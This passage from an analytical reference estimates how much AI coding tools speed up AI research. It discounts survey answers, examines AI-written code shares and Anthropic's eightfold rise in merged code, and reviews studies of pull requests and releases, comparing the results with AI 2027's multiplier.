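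The factor is uncertain even for that trial. It ranges from 1.3 to 1.7 across the confidence interval for the measured speed, which would reduce 4x to between 2.3x and 3.1x.

There is also more than one way to apply the discount. METR expresses the developers' error as 40 percentage points, because they thought AI had cut their time by 20% when it had added 19%. Someone who reports a 4x speedup is claiming to need 75% less time. Adding back 39 points leaves a saving of 36%, or a 1.6x speedup. The table applies both versions.

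| Survey answer | As reported | Divided by 1.5 | With 39 points of time added back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2025 (mean) | 1.5x | 1.0x | 0.9x |
| Anthropic, February 2026 (median) | 2x | 1.3x | 1.1x |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview poll (geometric mean) | 4x | 2.7x | 1.6x |
| METR, speed (median) | 3x | 2.0x | 1.4x |
| METR, value (lowest median) | 1.4x | 0.9x | 0.9x |
| METR, value (highest median) | 2x | 1.3x | 1.1x |

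Division seems the better rule, because adding back 39 points would cap every discounted speedup at 2.6x, even if AI did the work instantly. But division implies that Anthropic's staff gained nothing from Claude in August 2025 and, if we use the lowest of the value medians, that the typical worker in METR's survey was slightly less productive with AI in early 2026. Both results are possible but doubtful, and the second is hard to reconcile with METR's view that AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier. The discount may therefore be too large for these survey answers.

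The 2.7x figure for Anthropic is close to the 2.83x researcher uplift that Kwa derived from the growth in Anthropic's code. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but both figures depend on shaky assumptions.

In principle, one could correct the 4x for both misjudged speed and the gap between speed and value. The two corrections don't overlap much. METR's developers fixed their lists of tasks before they knew whether they could use AI, so switching to less valuable tasks can't explain why they misjudged their speed. Together, the corrections would reduce 4x to between 1.3x and 1.8x.

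#### What the discounted answers imply for research speed

The progress multiplier implied by the Mythos Preview poll depends on whether staff were describing their whole job or only their coding. These figures use the earlier central assumptions, under which coding took half of researchers' time.

| Interpretation of the 4x | Progress multiplier as reported | After dividing by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
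| Whole job | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Coding only | 1.30 to 1.46 | 1.23 to 1.31 |

What staff meant by their answers matters more than whether we apply the discount. Even the discounted answer exceeds AI 2027's figure of 1.5 for early 2026 if they meant their whole job, and even the undiscounted answer is below it if they meant only coding. Correcting for both misjudged speed and the gap between speed and value gives a multiplier of 1.1 to 1.4.

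The highest median for value in METR's survey, 2x, is meant to cover the whole job. It gives a multiplier of 1.46 as reported and 1.18 after the discount. The respondents' forecast of 2.5x for March 2027 would give about 1.7, while AI 2027 assigns a multiplier of 4 to that month. However, most respondents do not work at leading AI laboratories, where staff may have better tools and more practice with them.

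### Why the discount may not carry over

The factor of 1.5 comes from 16 people working on large projects that they knew very well. Other groups can underestimate their gains. In the trial by Peng and colleagues, the freelancers with Copilot estimated a gain of 35% but were 2.26 times as fast as the others. Their ratio of perceived to measured speed was about 0.6, so dividing by it would have raised their estimates. METR knows of no study except its own that compared survey and experimental results for the same people on the same measure, but the Copilot trial came close.

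Kwa thinks the developers in METR's trial misjudged AI's effect partly because they were inexperienced with it, a problem he doesn't think Anthropic's staff have. That would justify discounting the staff's estimates less, but the trial provided little evidence that inexperience explained the slowdown. Unlike METR's developers, Anthropic's staff also work for the company that makes the tool, which gives them additional reasons to overestimate its effect.

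A single correction factor may not fit everyone, even within one group. TFD's reanalysis of METR's late-2025 trial suggested that AI helped much more for some developers and tasks than for others. Some of the differences between people's survey answers could therefore be real, and dividing every answer by 1.5 doesn't separate the people who gain a lot from those who only think they do.

The tools have also changed since early 2025, when developers often had to judge whether AI had made a two-hour task somewhat shorter or longer. By 2026, an agent could do some tasks in minutes that would have taken a day by hand. Developers can more easily tell that such a task went faster, but they have more trouble estimating by how much, especially if they haven't done one by hand for a year. Their estimates could therefore be more or less accurate than in early 2025.

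There is also no good recent trial from which to calculate a new factor. METR (2026) could not measure speed reliably in late 2025 because of selection effects. Dividing the speedup developers believed they got on all their work by the speedup measured only on the tasks they submitted would overstate how wrong they were.

Finally, some respondents may already have discounted their answers. METR published the results of its first trial in July 2025, and Anthropic discusses them in its study. If METR's staff lowered their estimates because of those results, dividing the estimates by 1.5 would correct for the same error twice.

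METR's respondents recalled a speedup of 1.3x for March 2025, which is about what the developers in its first trial had predicted for themselves at the time. Another year of experience had apparently not lowered people's opinion of early-2025 tools. If people overestimate by the same factor every year, the rise from 1.3x to 2x still represents a real improvement of about 50%, but the surveys can't show whether that factor has stayed the same.

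METR recommends that AI companies ask about value instead of speed, and that they ask managers or people who study productivity, who may judge more soberly than the staff. It would also like to survey the same people over several years to see whether the gains they report match their forecasts. For the question about giving up AI for pay, it proposes actually taking away some respondents' access for a month.

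## Shares of AI-written code and lines merged at AI laboratories

Companies can count code without relying on engineers' estimates of their own productivity. By spring 2026, Google reported that AI generated 75% of its new code, and Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code. Anthropic also found that its engineers were each merging eight times as much code as in 2024.

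The eightfold rise is stronger evidence of research speed than the two shares, which are a poor guide to it. In July 2026, Thomas Kwa used the rise to estimate that coding agents alone made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive. Greenblatt's formula converts that to a progress multiplier of about 1.7, above the 1.5 that AI 2027 assumed for early 2026. But the estimate depends on how much the extra code is worth, which nobody outside Anthropic can check.

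### What counts as AI-written

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2024), told investors in October that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. In *Cloud Next ’26*, Pichai (2026) put the share at 75% in April, up from 50% the previous fall. He did not explain either time how Google calculates the share.

The share of code attributed to AI depends heavily on how it is counted. *AI in software engineering at Google* (Chandra and Tabachnyk, 2024) reported a share of 50% four months before Pichai's first figure. That share was the number of characters engineers accepted from AI suggestions, divided by the total they either accepted or typed by hand, excluding pasted text. *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features* (Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues, 2026) reported that, over four weeks in March 2025, AI code completion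 supplied 70.6% of characters if pasted text was excluded and 28.7% if it was included. These figures imply that, in the count that included pasted text, about 59% of the characters were pasted and only 12% were typed.

Depending on the definition, AI supplied either most of the code or less than a third of it in the same four weeks. If Google changed its definition between 2024 and 2026, that could explain part of the rise from 25% to 75%.

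The share can also rise without any improvement in the model. Tabachnyk and colleagues raised it by 41% in relative terms by reusing earlier suggestions, so that more suggestions reached engineers in time.

Anthropic measures the share of lines of code merged to production that it can attribute to Claude. This share was in the low single digits before the company released Claude Code as a research preview in February 2025, and above 80% in May 2026. Anthropic considers this figure conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's lines and the lines not attributed to Claude include code that other software generated automatically. The company's leaders have estimated 90% or more, but their estimates include scripts and experimental code. These broader estimates may be more relevant to research speed, since much of a researcher's code serves a single experiment and never gets merged.

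| Date | Company | Share | What the company counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Google | 50% | Characters from code completion, without pasted text |
| October 2024 | Google | More than 25% | "New code", not defined further |
| Before February 2025 | Anthropic | Low single digits | Merged lines attributed to Claude |
| March 2025 | Google | 28.7% or 70.6% | Characters from code completion, with or without pasted text |
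| Fall 2025 | Google | 50% | "New code", not defined further |
| April 2026 | Google | 75% | "New code", not defined further |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | More than 80% | Merged lines attributed to Claude |

Pichai himself called the 75% figure "meaningless" in October 2026 because AI now has some influence on every piece of code Google's engineers touch, according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*. Once engineers describe a change in words and an agent makes it, the share mostly reflects how they enter their code.

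### Amodei's prediction of 90%

In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. He added that in twelve months AI "may" be writing essentially all of it, though programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the main design decisions.

The six months ended in September 2025. The next month, Amodei said in an interview that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and several companies it worked with. When the interviewer asked whether Claude wrote 90% of all of Anthropic's code, he said it did on many teams, but not uniformly.

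Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code had failed, even if read charitably as applying only to Anthropic. Drawing partly on private conversations with employees, it estimated that AI wrote about 50% of merged lines across the company and about 90% on a minority of teams. Counting every useful script, the share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%. Redwood Research expected a reasonable version of the prediction to come true between December 2025 and June 2026, 9 to 15 months after Amodei made it.

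Anthropic's figure fits this fairly well. Fourteen months after the prediction, the share of merged lines was above 80%, and counting the work by Claude that Anthropic's tracking misses might bring it to 90%. The prediction was therefore several months too early for Anthropic, and earlier still for everyone else. Google was at 50% when the six months ended. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) cites a survey by the software company Sonar, in which 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted with 42% of their code in 2025.

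The twelve-month part is harder to judge because Amodei hedged it with "may". It had come true for some individuals by then. Nolan (2026) reports in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, had not written any code himself for more than two months. In Daring Fireball's blog post *Claim Chowder* (2026), a writer who had saved the prediction for a year, expecting to laugh at it, concluded that Amodei wasn't exactly right but had mainly oversimplified.

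Amodei has complained that people thought he was wrong because Anthropic hadn't dismissed 90% of its engineers. He says a company where Claude writes 90% of the code usually needs "just as many software engineers" (quoted in Tech Newsday, *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude*, 2026). By his account, they edit Claude's code, write the hardest 10% themselves or supervise several agents.

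### Why a share is not a speedup

Let s be the share of code that AI writes, and let h be the amount of code people write themselves, as a multiple of what they wrote before AI. Total code output has then changed by a factor of

h / (1 − s)

When AI writes 80% of the code (s = 80%), total output is five times as high if people write as much as they used to (h = 1), but unchanged if they write a fifth as much (h = 0.2). Google's rise from 25% to 75% could likewise mean that its engineers produce three times as much code, or that they produce the same amount and write a third as much of it themselves as before. Pichai gave no figure for the total amount of code.

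Total output doesn't measure speedup either, because typing takes only part of a programmer's time. Google's figures allow a rough check. In June 2024, AI was completing half of the characters its engineers entered, excluding pasted text. If programming were all typing and checking suggestions took no time, tasks would have taken half as long. In Google's randomized trial that summer, AI cut task time by about 21%, or 40% at the upper end of the confidence interval.

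An AI tool that writes a small share of code can save a comparatively large share of time. Google Research's *ML-Enhanced Code Completion Improves Developer Productivity* (2022) reports that an early tool wrote 2.6% of code and shortened coding iterations by 6%. Perhaps a suggestion saves an engineer from looking something up as well as from typing it. Between 2022 and 2024, the share of code written by AI rose about nineteenfold, while the time saved rose at most three- or fourfold, as far as the two measurements can be compared.

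Google's researchers treat the share of AI-written code as a proxy and measure productivity separately. Tabachnyk and colleagues compared 36,000 developers who began using an AI editing feature in 2024 with 18,000 who did not. Those who adopted it submitted 17.5% more changes a month, but their active coding time per change did not fall significantly. The comparison was not randomized, and developers may have adopted the feature just as they entered a busy period of coding.

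Redwood Research guesses that engineers at Anthropic would be less than twice as productive if AI wrote 90% of the code. AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of low-value code, which raises the AI-written share much more than it raises useful output. Staff may also use Claude wherever they can, to learn how to work with it and to test the company's own product. A reader of the post objected that engineers remain responsible for the quality of what they merge, and expected at least a fourfold gain from a 90% share. But well-written code can still have little value. A flawless dashboard that nobody needed raises the share as much as the same number of lines implementing a better training method.

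### Eight times as much code

Anthropic has published both Claude's share of its code and the growth in output per engineer, so we can solve for h, the amount of code each engineer produces without Claude relative to 2024. With eight times the output and an 80% share, h would be 8 × 0.2 = 1.6. That is hard to believe, since some Anthropic staff have not typed any code for months. More likely, the other 20% includes code written by Claude and by automatic tools, which is the reason Anthropic gives for calling its share conservative. If Claude's true share were 90%, h would be 0.8.

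The eightfold figure is for the second quarter of 2026. Code per person was 2.5 times the baseline in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic gives the baseline as 2021–2025 in one place and 2024 in another. Output was flat from 2021 to 2024, so any baseline within those years gives the same multiple, and Kwa uses all four years.

Anthropic's 8x figure is based on a mean (all the code divided by the number of contributors), although the company writes of the "typical" engineer. A few people who run many agents at once could therefore account for much of the increase. Anthropic also warns that the figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. The company says it doesn't reward people for the number of lines they write, which removes one reason to pad the count.

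### Kwa's inference

The conversion formulas earlier in this reference began with g, the coding uplift per hour. Anthropic has not published g, so Kwa starts from M, the growth in code output per person. Under Cobb-Douglas, researchers go on spending the same share of their time (β) on coding, which makes M equal to g. If β is 0.5, researcher uplift is

U = M^β = 8^0.5 = 2.83

With any other elasticity of substitution (σ), researchers change how much of their time they spend coding, and M differs from g. Kwa shows that the quantities are related by

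M = g^σ / U^(σ − 1)

Combining this with the earlier formula for U gives the coding uplift and the researcher uplift that fit an eightfold rise in output.

| Elasticity (σ) | Coding uplift implied (g) | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8.0x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

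The elasticity hardly affects the answer. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers whose coding speeds up will shift their time to everything else, so code output can only have risen eightfold if each hour of coding yields far more than before. The extra code is worth little, but the researchers have gained a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, the extra code is worth more, but researchers spend most of their day on it, so a much smaller speedup explains the eightfold rise. In both cases the researchers end up a little less than three times as productive.

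That the two effects cancel so neatly is partly a coincidence. Near σ = 1, raising σ by one unit changes the logarithm of U by about

β(1 − β) × [(ln M)² / 2 − ln M]

The bracket is zero when M is e², or about 7.4. At M = 8, one unit of σ changes the uplift by only about 2%. At M = 2.5, Anthropic's figure for late 2025, the same change in σ would change the uplift by about 12% in the opposite direction.

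The estimate is much more sensitive to β, which moved it between 1.9x and 4.3x in the earlier example. Records of how staff spent their time before 2025, if Anthropic has them, would narrow that range more than anything else. Comparing them with how staff spend their time now would also give an estimate of σ.

#### Low-stakes and high-stakes code

AI probably speeds up writing a throwaway plotting script more than writing the code for a large training run. Kwa therefore splits code into low-stakes and high-stakes code and assumes that the speedup for high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup for low-stakes code. If AI speeds up writing scripts eightfold, it speeds up writing training code twofold. He treats the two kinds of code as complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5.

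If low-stakes code used to take half of all coding time, an eightfold rise in lines requires AI to make low-stakes coding 22.6 times as fast and high-stakes coding 2.8 times as fast, which gives a researcher uplift of 2.49x. The uplift falls to 2.33x if low-stakes code took 90% of coding time and rises to 2.66x if it took 30%. Kwa rejects shares below 30% because they would need speedups above 45x, and shares above 90% because they would leave almost no time for code review and big experiments.

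His range of 2.33x to 2.66x is too narrow because he holds the elasticity between the two kinds of code fixed. When he varies that elasticity from 0.5 to 2, the upper figure moves by 17% and the lower by 11%, which widens the range to roughly 2.1x to 3.1x. Anthropic could replace the assumed split with data by counting merged lines separately for its training code, its products and its internal tools.

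Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5x for coding agents alone. He speaks only for himself, and says that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

### Are the new lines worth as much as the old ones?

All of this assumes that a line of code merged in 2026 is as good as one merged in 2024.

AI may use more lines of code to do the same thing. Kwa estimates this effect from ten developers in METR's early-2025 trial whose tasks with and without AI he could compare. They added 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI (95% interval 1.22 to 2.57), an estimate he calls sketchy. Dividing the 8-fold rise in lines by 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold rise in real output, and his model with two kinds of code then gives a researcher uplift of 1.84x to 2.08x. AI 2027's progress multiplier of 1.5 requires 2.09x, so this correction alone is enough to bring the estimate from above AI 2027's figure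 to below it.

The correction may be too large. METR's paper adjusted for the forecast length of each task and found 47% more code with AI, which would reduce the eightfold rise only to 5.4-fold. Some of the additional lines may also have been useful tests or features. Kwa points out that AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code when output reached 2.5 times its old level, and that most of the growth came after that. He has heard nothing to suggest that newer models write much wordier code. Even if wordiness explained the whole rise to 2.5x, the 3.2-fold growth from 2.5x to 8x would still give an uplift of 1.8x under Cobb-Douglas. This argument would fail if people have stopped reading the code, because nobody would then notice it getting longer.

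Anthropic could largely resolve the matter by randomly sampling changes from 2024 and 2026 and comparing how many lines similar bug fixes and features took in each year.

#### Code that is barely useful

Some of the new code may be barely useful. Under Cobb-Douglas with β at 0.5, the uplift falls below 2x only if useful output rose less than fourfold. If a barely useful line is worth a tenth of an ordinary one, about 56% of the lines merged would have to be barely useful for that to happen.

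The earlier estimates of work that would not have happened without AI were somewhat lower, at 27% for Anthropic's staff and about 47% for one METR employee. If we apply these shares to Anthropic's merged lines and value all of that code at a tenth, the uplift is 2.5x with the first share and 2.1x with the second. The true share of lines could be higher, because people may be more willing to let an agent write a lot of code when little depends on the result. Kwa's formulas already allow for some loss of value when σ is low, so subtracting it again could count it twice.

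Work that nobody would have done by hand can still be valuable. In April 2026, Claude produced over 800 fixes that made one class of errors at Anthropic a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. No company would have assigned an engineer to that problem for four years, but the fixes may well have been worth months of an engineer's time.

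Anthropic could look up how long each merged change stayed in the codebase and how often anyone ran it. It could also take a sample of changes and ask the people who made them whether they would have made them without AI, and what other work they would have given up.

#### Coding because it is enjoyable

Kwa's model also assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly. They may not do so if they enjoy coding with an agent, or if they are following company policy or habit.

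Suppose that σ is 1, so that researchers should spend half their time coding, but they spend 70% because they enjoy it. They produce eight times as much code but only 60% as much of everything else. Their uplift is (8 × 0.6)^0.5 = 2.19x, compared with 2.83x for researchers who produced the same amount of code in half their time.

Anthropic could not detect this problem from time records alone, because researchers would also spend 70% of their time coding if σ were 1.5 and they were acting rationally. In that case, Kwa's model gives an uplift of 2.86x. Anthropic would also need to measure research output, such as the number of useful experiments each team completes, and check whether the people who spend the most time coding also make the most discoveries.

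#### Who counts as a contributor

Anthropic divides the lines of code merged by the number of people who merged anything in the previous twelve months. If salespeople have begun to merge occasional changes, they pull the average down, and the rise for engineers is larger than 8x. If occasional contributors have stopped merging code, the average rises without anyone working faster. Kwa thinks neither effect is large. The increase could also be concentrated among people who build products, which would matter less for research. A breakdown by role, with medians, for people who were at the company in both 2024 and 2026 would resolve these questions.

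### How far the objections reduce the estimate

Kwa thinks it would take very large effects to bring the uplift below 2x. His METR colleague Nate Rush finds a doubling plausible but objects to drawing such a firm conclusion from a single metric, and he is more worried than Kwa about which people the figure covers. Rush thinks the argument fails if AI's code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and about half of it has very little value, because real output would then have risen only about 2.5-fold.

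The table gives a progress multiplier for each objection, calculated with Greenblatt's central exponent of 0.55. Except for the ranges, the multipliers also assume a Cobb-Douglas production function, with coding taking up half of researchers' time.

| Assumption about the eightfold rise | Researcher uplift | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| All lines are worth as much as before | 2.83x | 1.77 |
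| AI helps less with high-stakes code | 2.33x to 2.66x | 1.59 to 1.71 |
| The same, and code is 1.83 times as wordy | 1.84x to 2.08x | 1.40 to 1.50 |
| Half of the lines are worth a tenth as much | 2.10x | 1.50 |
| Coding takes 70% of time because people enjoy it | 2.19x | 1.54 |
| Rush's example | 1.58x | 1.29 |

No single objection lowers the multiplier far below 1.5, but combining two does. A wordiness factor of 1.83, together with the enjoyment example and the low-value lines, would reduce the uplift to 1.2x and the multiplier to 1.1. These figures are probably too pessimistic, since the code people write for fun likely overlaps heavily with the low-value code.

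The speedup could also be higher than 2.83x. Kwa assumes that AI speeds up only coding. If it also made the rest of a researcher's work 1.3 times as fast, the figure would be 3.22x. Output was also still rising during the quarter, and Kwa extrapolates that it would be more than ten times the old level by the end of June. His estimate is compatible with Anthropic's statement that AI had not yet doubled the company's overall pace of progress, because that pace also depends on compute.

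AI 2027's figure is for early 2026, when less of the increase had happened. Under Cobb-Douglas, with no reduction for any of the objections, the 2.5-fold output of late 2025 gives a multiplier of 1.3, and the 5.8-fold output of the first quarter of 2026 gives 1.6. If the code was 1.83 times as wordy, the first-quarter multiplier falls to 1.4.

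## Code output and finished software in companies and open repositories

The laboratories' line counts don't show whether more code leads to more finished work. Two large studies from 2026 looked at later stages of development. At a company that had told its engineers to double their output, pull requests per developer roughly doubled. Among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases (packaged versions of a program) by only 30%.

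Neither study covered an AI laboratory or assigned AI at random. But they show where extra code gets held up, and some of the same obstacles exist in AI research.

### A company that ordered a doubling

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured in merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Output grew 2.3-fold among the 246 developers who were active throughout, so staff turnover does not explain the rise.

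The 2.09x also includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues measured how each developer's output changed after first using Cursor or Claude Code, then compared that with the change in coworkers' output over the same months. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effects of lasting differences between developers and of anything that affected everyone at once. Their main estimate is a 1.46x gain at the level of AI use in April 2026. About 12% came as soon as a developer adopted AI, and the rest built up with greater use.

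The estimated gain depends heavily on the method. Two stricter analyses, which compare adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted, give average gains of 1.14x and 1.18x, neither statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Another analysis gives 1.99x after nine months of use. He and colleagues argue that the stricter analyses understate a gain that grows over time. This is plausible, but the direction of the effect is much better established than its size.

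The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers apparently did not split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target. They worked on slightly more days, which accounts for at most a fifth of the gain. Bug fixes grew faster than new features, and He and colleagues could not tell how many of the bugs came from AI-written code.

He and colleagues consider their estimates closer to an upper bound than to an industry average. The company was young and keen on AI, and it set no limit on spending. Its monthly bill for Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months. It also had many new repositories, where adopting AI raised output by 44%. In repositories created before 2022, the gain was only 12% and could have been due to chance. This fits the slowdown METR found on mature open-source projects.

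The bound may not apply to AI laboratories, which have even more reason to adopt AI quickly. Lines changed per developer had risen about 2.4-fold at this company by April 2026, while merged lines per person at Anthropic had risen 5.8-fold by the first quarter.

### Who reviews the extra code

The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The company handled the increase mainly by shifting review to AI. The share of pull requests with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%.

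Pull requests labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging or closing than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Engineers merged 85% of pull requests, down from 91%, and the share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly. These are weak tests of quality, because a company that approves changes without reading them will also merge most of them. Code can also become harder to maintain without anyone undoing it.

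Studies disagree on whether AI makes code harder to maintain. In a survey of earlier work, He and colleagues cite their own group's study of open-source projects that adopted Cursor, which found faster development in the short term and more complex code in the long term. They also cite research by Xu and colleagues, who found that AI-assisted programming increased the maintenance work left to a shrinking group of experienced reviewers. Borg and colleagues, however, ran a controlled experiment in which developers extended code that others had written with AI, and found that this code was no harder to maintain. The experiment has the stronger design, but it cannot show what happens when a project accumulates such code over several years.

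Open-source projects face the same shortage of reviewers. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests people wrote with AI closed without an explicit review. Reviewing AI-written code may also take more time. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code. He et al. found no such increase at their company.

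### From lines of code to releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measures output at six stages, from lines of code to releases. It combines public GitHub records with Microsoft's internal data on who used GitHub Copilot, and covers three generations of tools: autocomplete, interactive agents that a developer supervises, and autonomous agents that submit their own pull requests.

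They matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active one year earlier and had opened a pull request on the corresponding date. Developers from the same year would have been a poor comparison because many may have used AI without leaving a public trace. The table shows the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three combined |
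|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3x |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9x |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5x |
| Repositories worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5x |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not measured | 1.3x |

The last column is the sum of the other three, which come from different samples. The autocomplete users adopted autocomplete in 2022 and the agent users adopted agents in 2025, so no single group of developers increased its output by 180%.

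The averages also give a developer who makes one commit a week as much weight as one who makes a hundred. If the first goes from 1 to 2 and the second from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but total commits rise by only 11%. AI helped the least active developers most. For the most active quarter, the three effects on commits were 21%, 62% and 7%, which add up to 1.9x instead of 2.8x. Engineers at AI laboratories are probably more like this group than like occasional contributors.

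#### Why the gains shrink

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. Someone has to turn lines into a working change, review it, fit it into the project and decide when to release it. If output at one stage rises by a factor G, output at the next rises by

[θ × G^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

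θ is the weight on the previous stage's output, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between that output and human effort. The best fit to the autocomplete results is θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which makes extra code a poor substitute for the human work that follows. With these values, the measured 3.3-fold rise in lines of code produces only about 9% more releases after five further stages, and unlimited code would produce hardly any more. The fixed-task bound on researcher uplift has a ceiling for much the same reason.

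The ceiling in this model is probably too low because the model holds human effort at the later stages fixed, which Demirer and colleagues call a significant simplification. In practice, a developer who spends less time coding can spend more time reviewing. Kwa's formula lets researchers reallocate their time, so the 0.25 from Demirer and colleagues is not an estimate of the elasticity in that formula.

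When Demirer and colleagues applied the model to interactive agents, it underpredicted the gains in files, commits and pull requests by about two thirds. They think this is because agents help directly with some of the later stages. If so, the gap between writing code and releasing software should narrow as tools take over more of the work.

The 30% increase in releases may also understate the gain in useful work. A project that issues a new version every month can put twice as many improvements into each one without releasing more often.

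#### More apps, but no more users

Demirer and colleagues also checked whether the additional software reached users. About 100,000 new apps appeared in Apple's App Store in April 2026, compared with 30,000–50,000 a month between 2023 and early 2025. The number of new extensions in the Chrome Web Store more than doubled between 2023 and mid-2026, and a long decline in new apps on Google Play ended. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no acceleration.

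Use of the new software did not rise with the number of apps. In their first three months, each month's new apps received about as many ratings in total on Apple's store, and as many downloads on Google's, as earlier months' apps had. Downloads of new Chrome extensions were already falling before agents arrived and continued to fall. The share of new apps on Apple's store with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%.

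Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether downloads stayed flat because the additional apps are worse or because people have no time to discover them. If limited attention is the reason, the flat downloads are little evidence about AI research, because a laboratory can use a better training method without first winning customers for it.

### Early adopters, changed tasks and inflated counts

To check whether developers had adopted AI just as a busy period began, Demirer and colleagues applied their method to two products without AI. GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, had no lasting effect on commits, while developers who adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software, made 23% more commits in the long run. Docker itself may increase commits, so Demirer and colleagues treat 23% as an upper limit on the bias from such timing, far below the 109% increase they estimate for interactive agents.

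Claude Code users made 29% more releases than before, while users of Codex and of Copilot's interactive agent made about as many as before. Claude Code may be the better tool, or it may have attracted more skilled or ambitious developers, which these tests do not rule out. The release figures also exclude everyone who had released nothing in the weeks before adoption, who make up most of the sample.

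The direction of cause and effect is uncertain too. In research by Heilman and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues, 16,223 Microsoft engineers submitted about 40% more pull requests in the weeks when they used Copilot most. An engineer with a lot of code to write will probably use Copilot more that week, whether or not it makes her faster.

AI also changes what people work on. At the company that ordered a doubling, managers who had written little code before gained the most from adopting AI. Their pull requests count the same as anyone else's, but the studies do not record what the managers would otherwise have done. Wordy AI code can also inflate line counts and may explain part of the 17-fold rise on GitHub, but it should affect pull requests and releases much less.

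The two studies also disagree about why the gains grew. Demirer and colleagues followed people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its launch and found that their output jumped when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. They credit better models, partly because early autocomplete users showed no similar growth while their model stayed the same. In the other study, He and colleagues emphasise accumulated use. When they tested for the effect of new models, a made-up release date in August 2025 produced as large an effect as some real ones. Neither study can separate the two explanations, because developers gained practice while the models improved.

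### The same bottlenecks in AI research

An experiment also requires several steps after someone writes its code. One is checking that the code tests what the researcher intended, because a hidden bug can produce a convincing but false result. This check should delay short scripts less than it delays commercial software or a laboratory's main training code.

Choosing what to build corresponds to choosing which experiments to run. Testing differs most, because ordinary software tests often finish in minutes, whereas researchers testing an idea have to wait for an experiment to run. A promising method then has to work at larger scale and alongside the laboratory's other improvements, much as new code has to fit into an existing product.

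*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined human review of code in 2,135 public repositories for AI research and development. By the end of the study period, 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without such traces, and the rate for those with traces was typically 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very active people caused it. Among the contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Public repositories may differ from a laboratory's private code, but some AI developers evidently accept a lot of code without a second person reading it.

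The table converts the productivity figures into progress multipliers, using the central assumptions and Cobb-Douglas for pull requests and commits. Releases already depend on design, review and integration, so the table treats them as total output and applies only Greenblatt's exponent. Applying the coding share as well would count those bottlenecks twice.

| Measure | Increase | Progress multiplier |
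|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, He and colleagues' main estimate | 1.46x | 1.11 |
| Pull requests, whole rise at the company | 2.09x | 1.22 |
| Commits, most active quarter of GitHub developers | 1.9x | 1.19 |
| Commits, average GitHub developer | 2.8x | 1.33 |
| Releases, GitHub | 1.3x | 1.16 |

All five estimates are below the multiplier of 1.5 that AI 2027 assumed for early 2026. They would be good estimates for a leading laboratory only if its staff gained about as much from AI as these developers did, and Anthropic's code counts suggest that its staff gained more. A multiplier of 1.5 would require a 4.4-fold coding uplift, which is more than twice the increase in pull requests at a company that made doubling them an official goal.

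## Laboratories' own measures of research speed

Anthropic has tried to measure nearly the same quantity that AI 2027 forecast. In its system cards for leading models from April to September 2026, the company considered whether AI had doubled the pace of its AI progress, and each time concluded that it had not.

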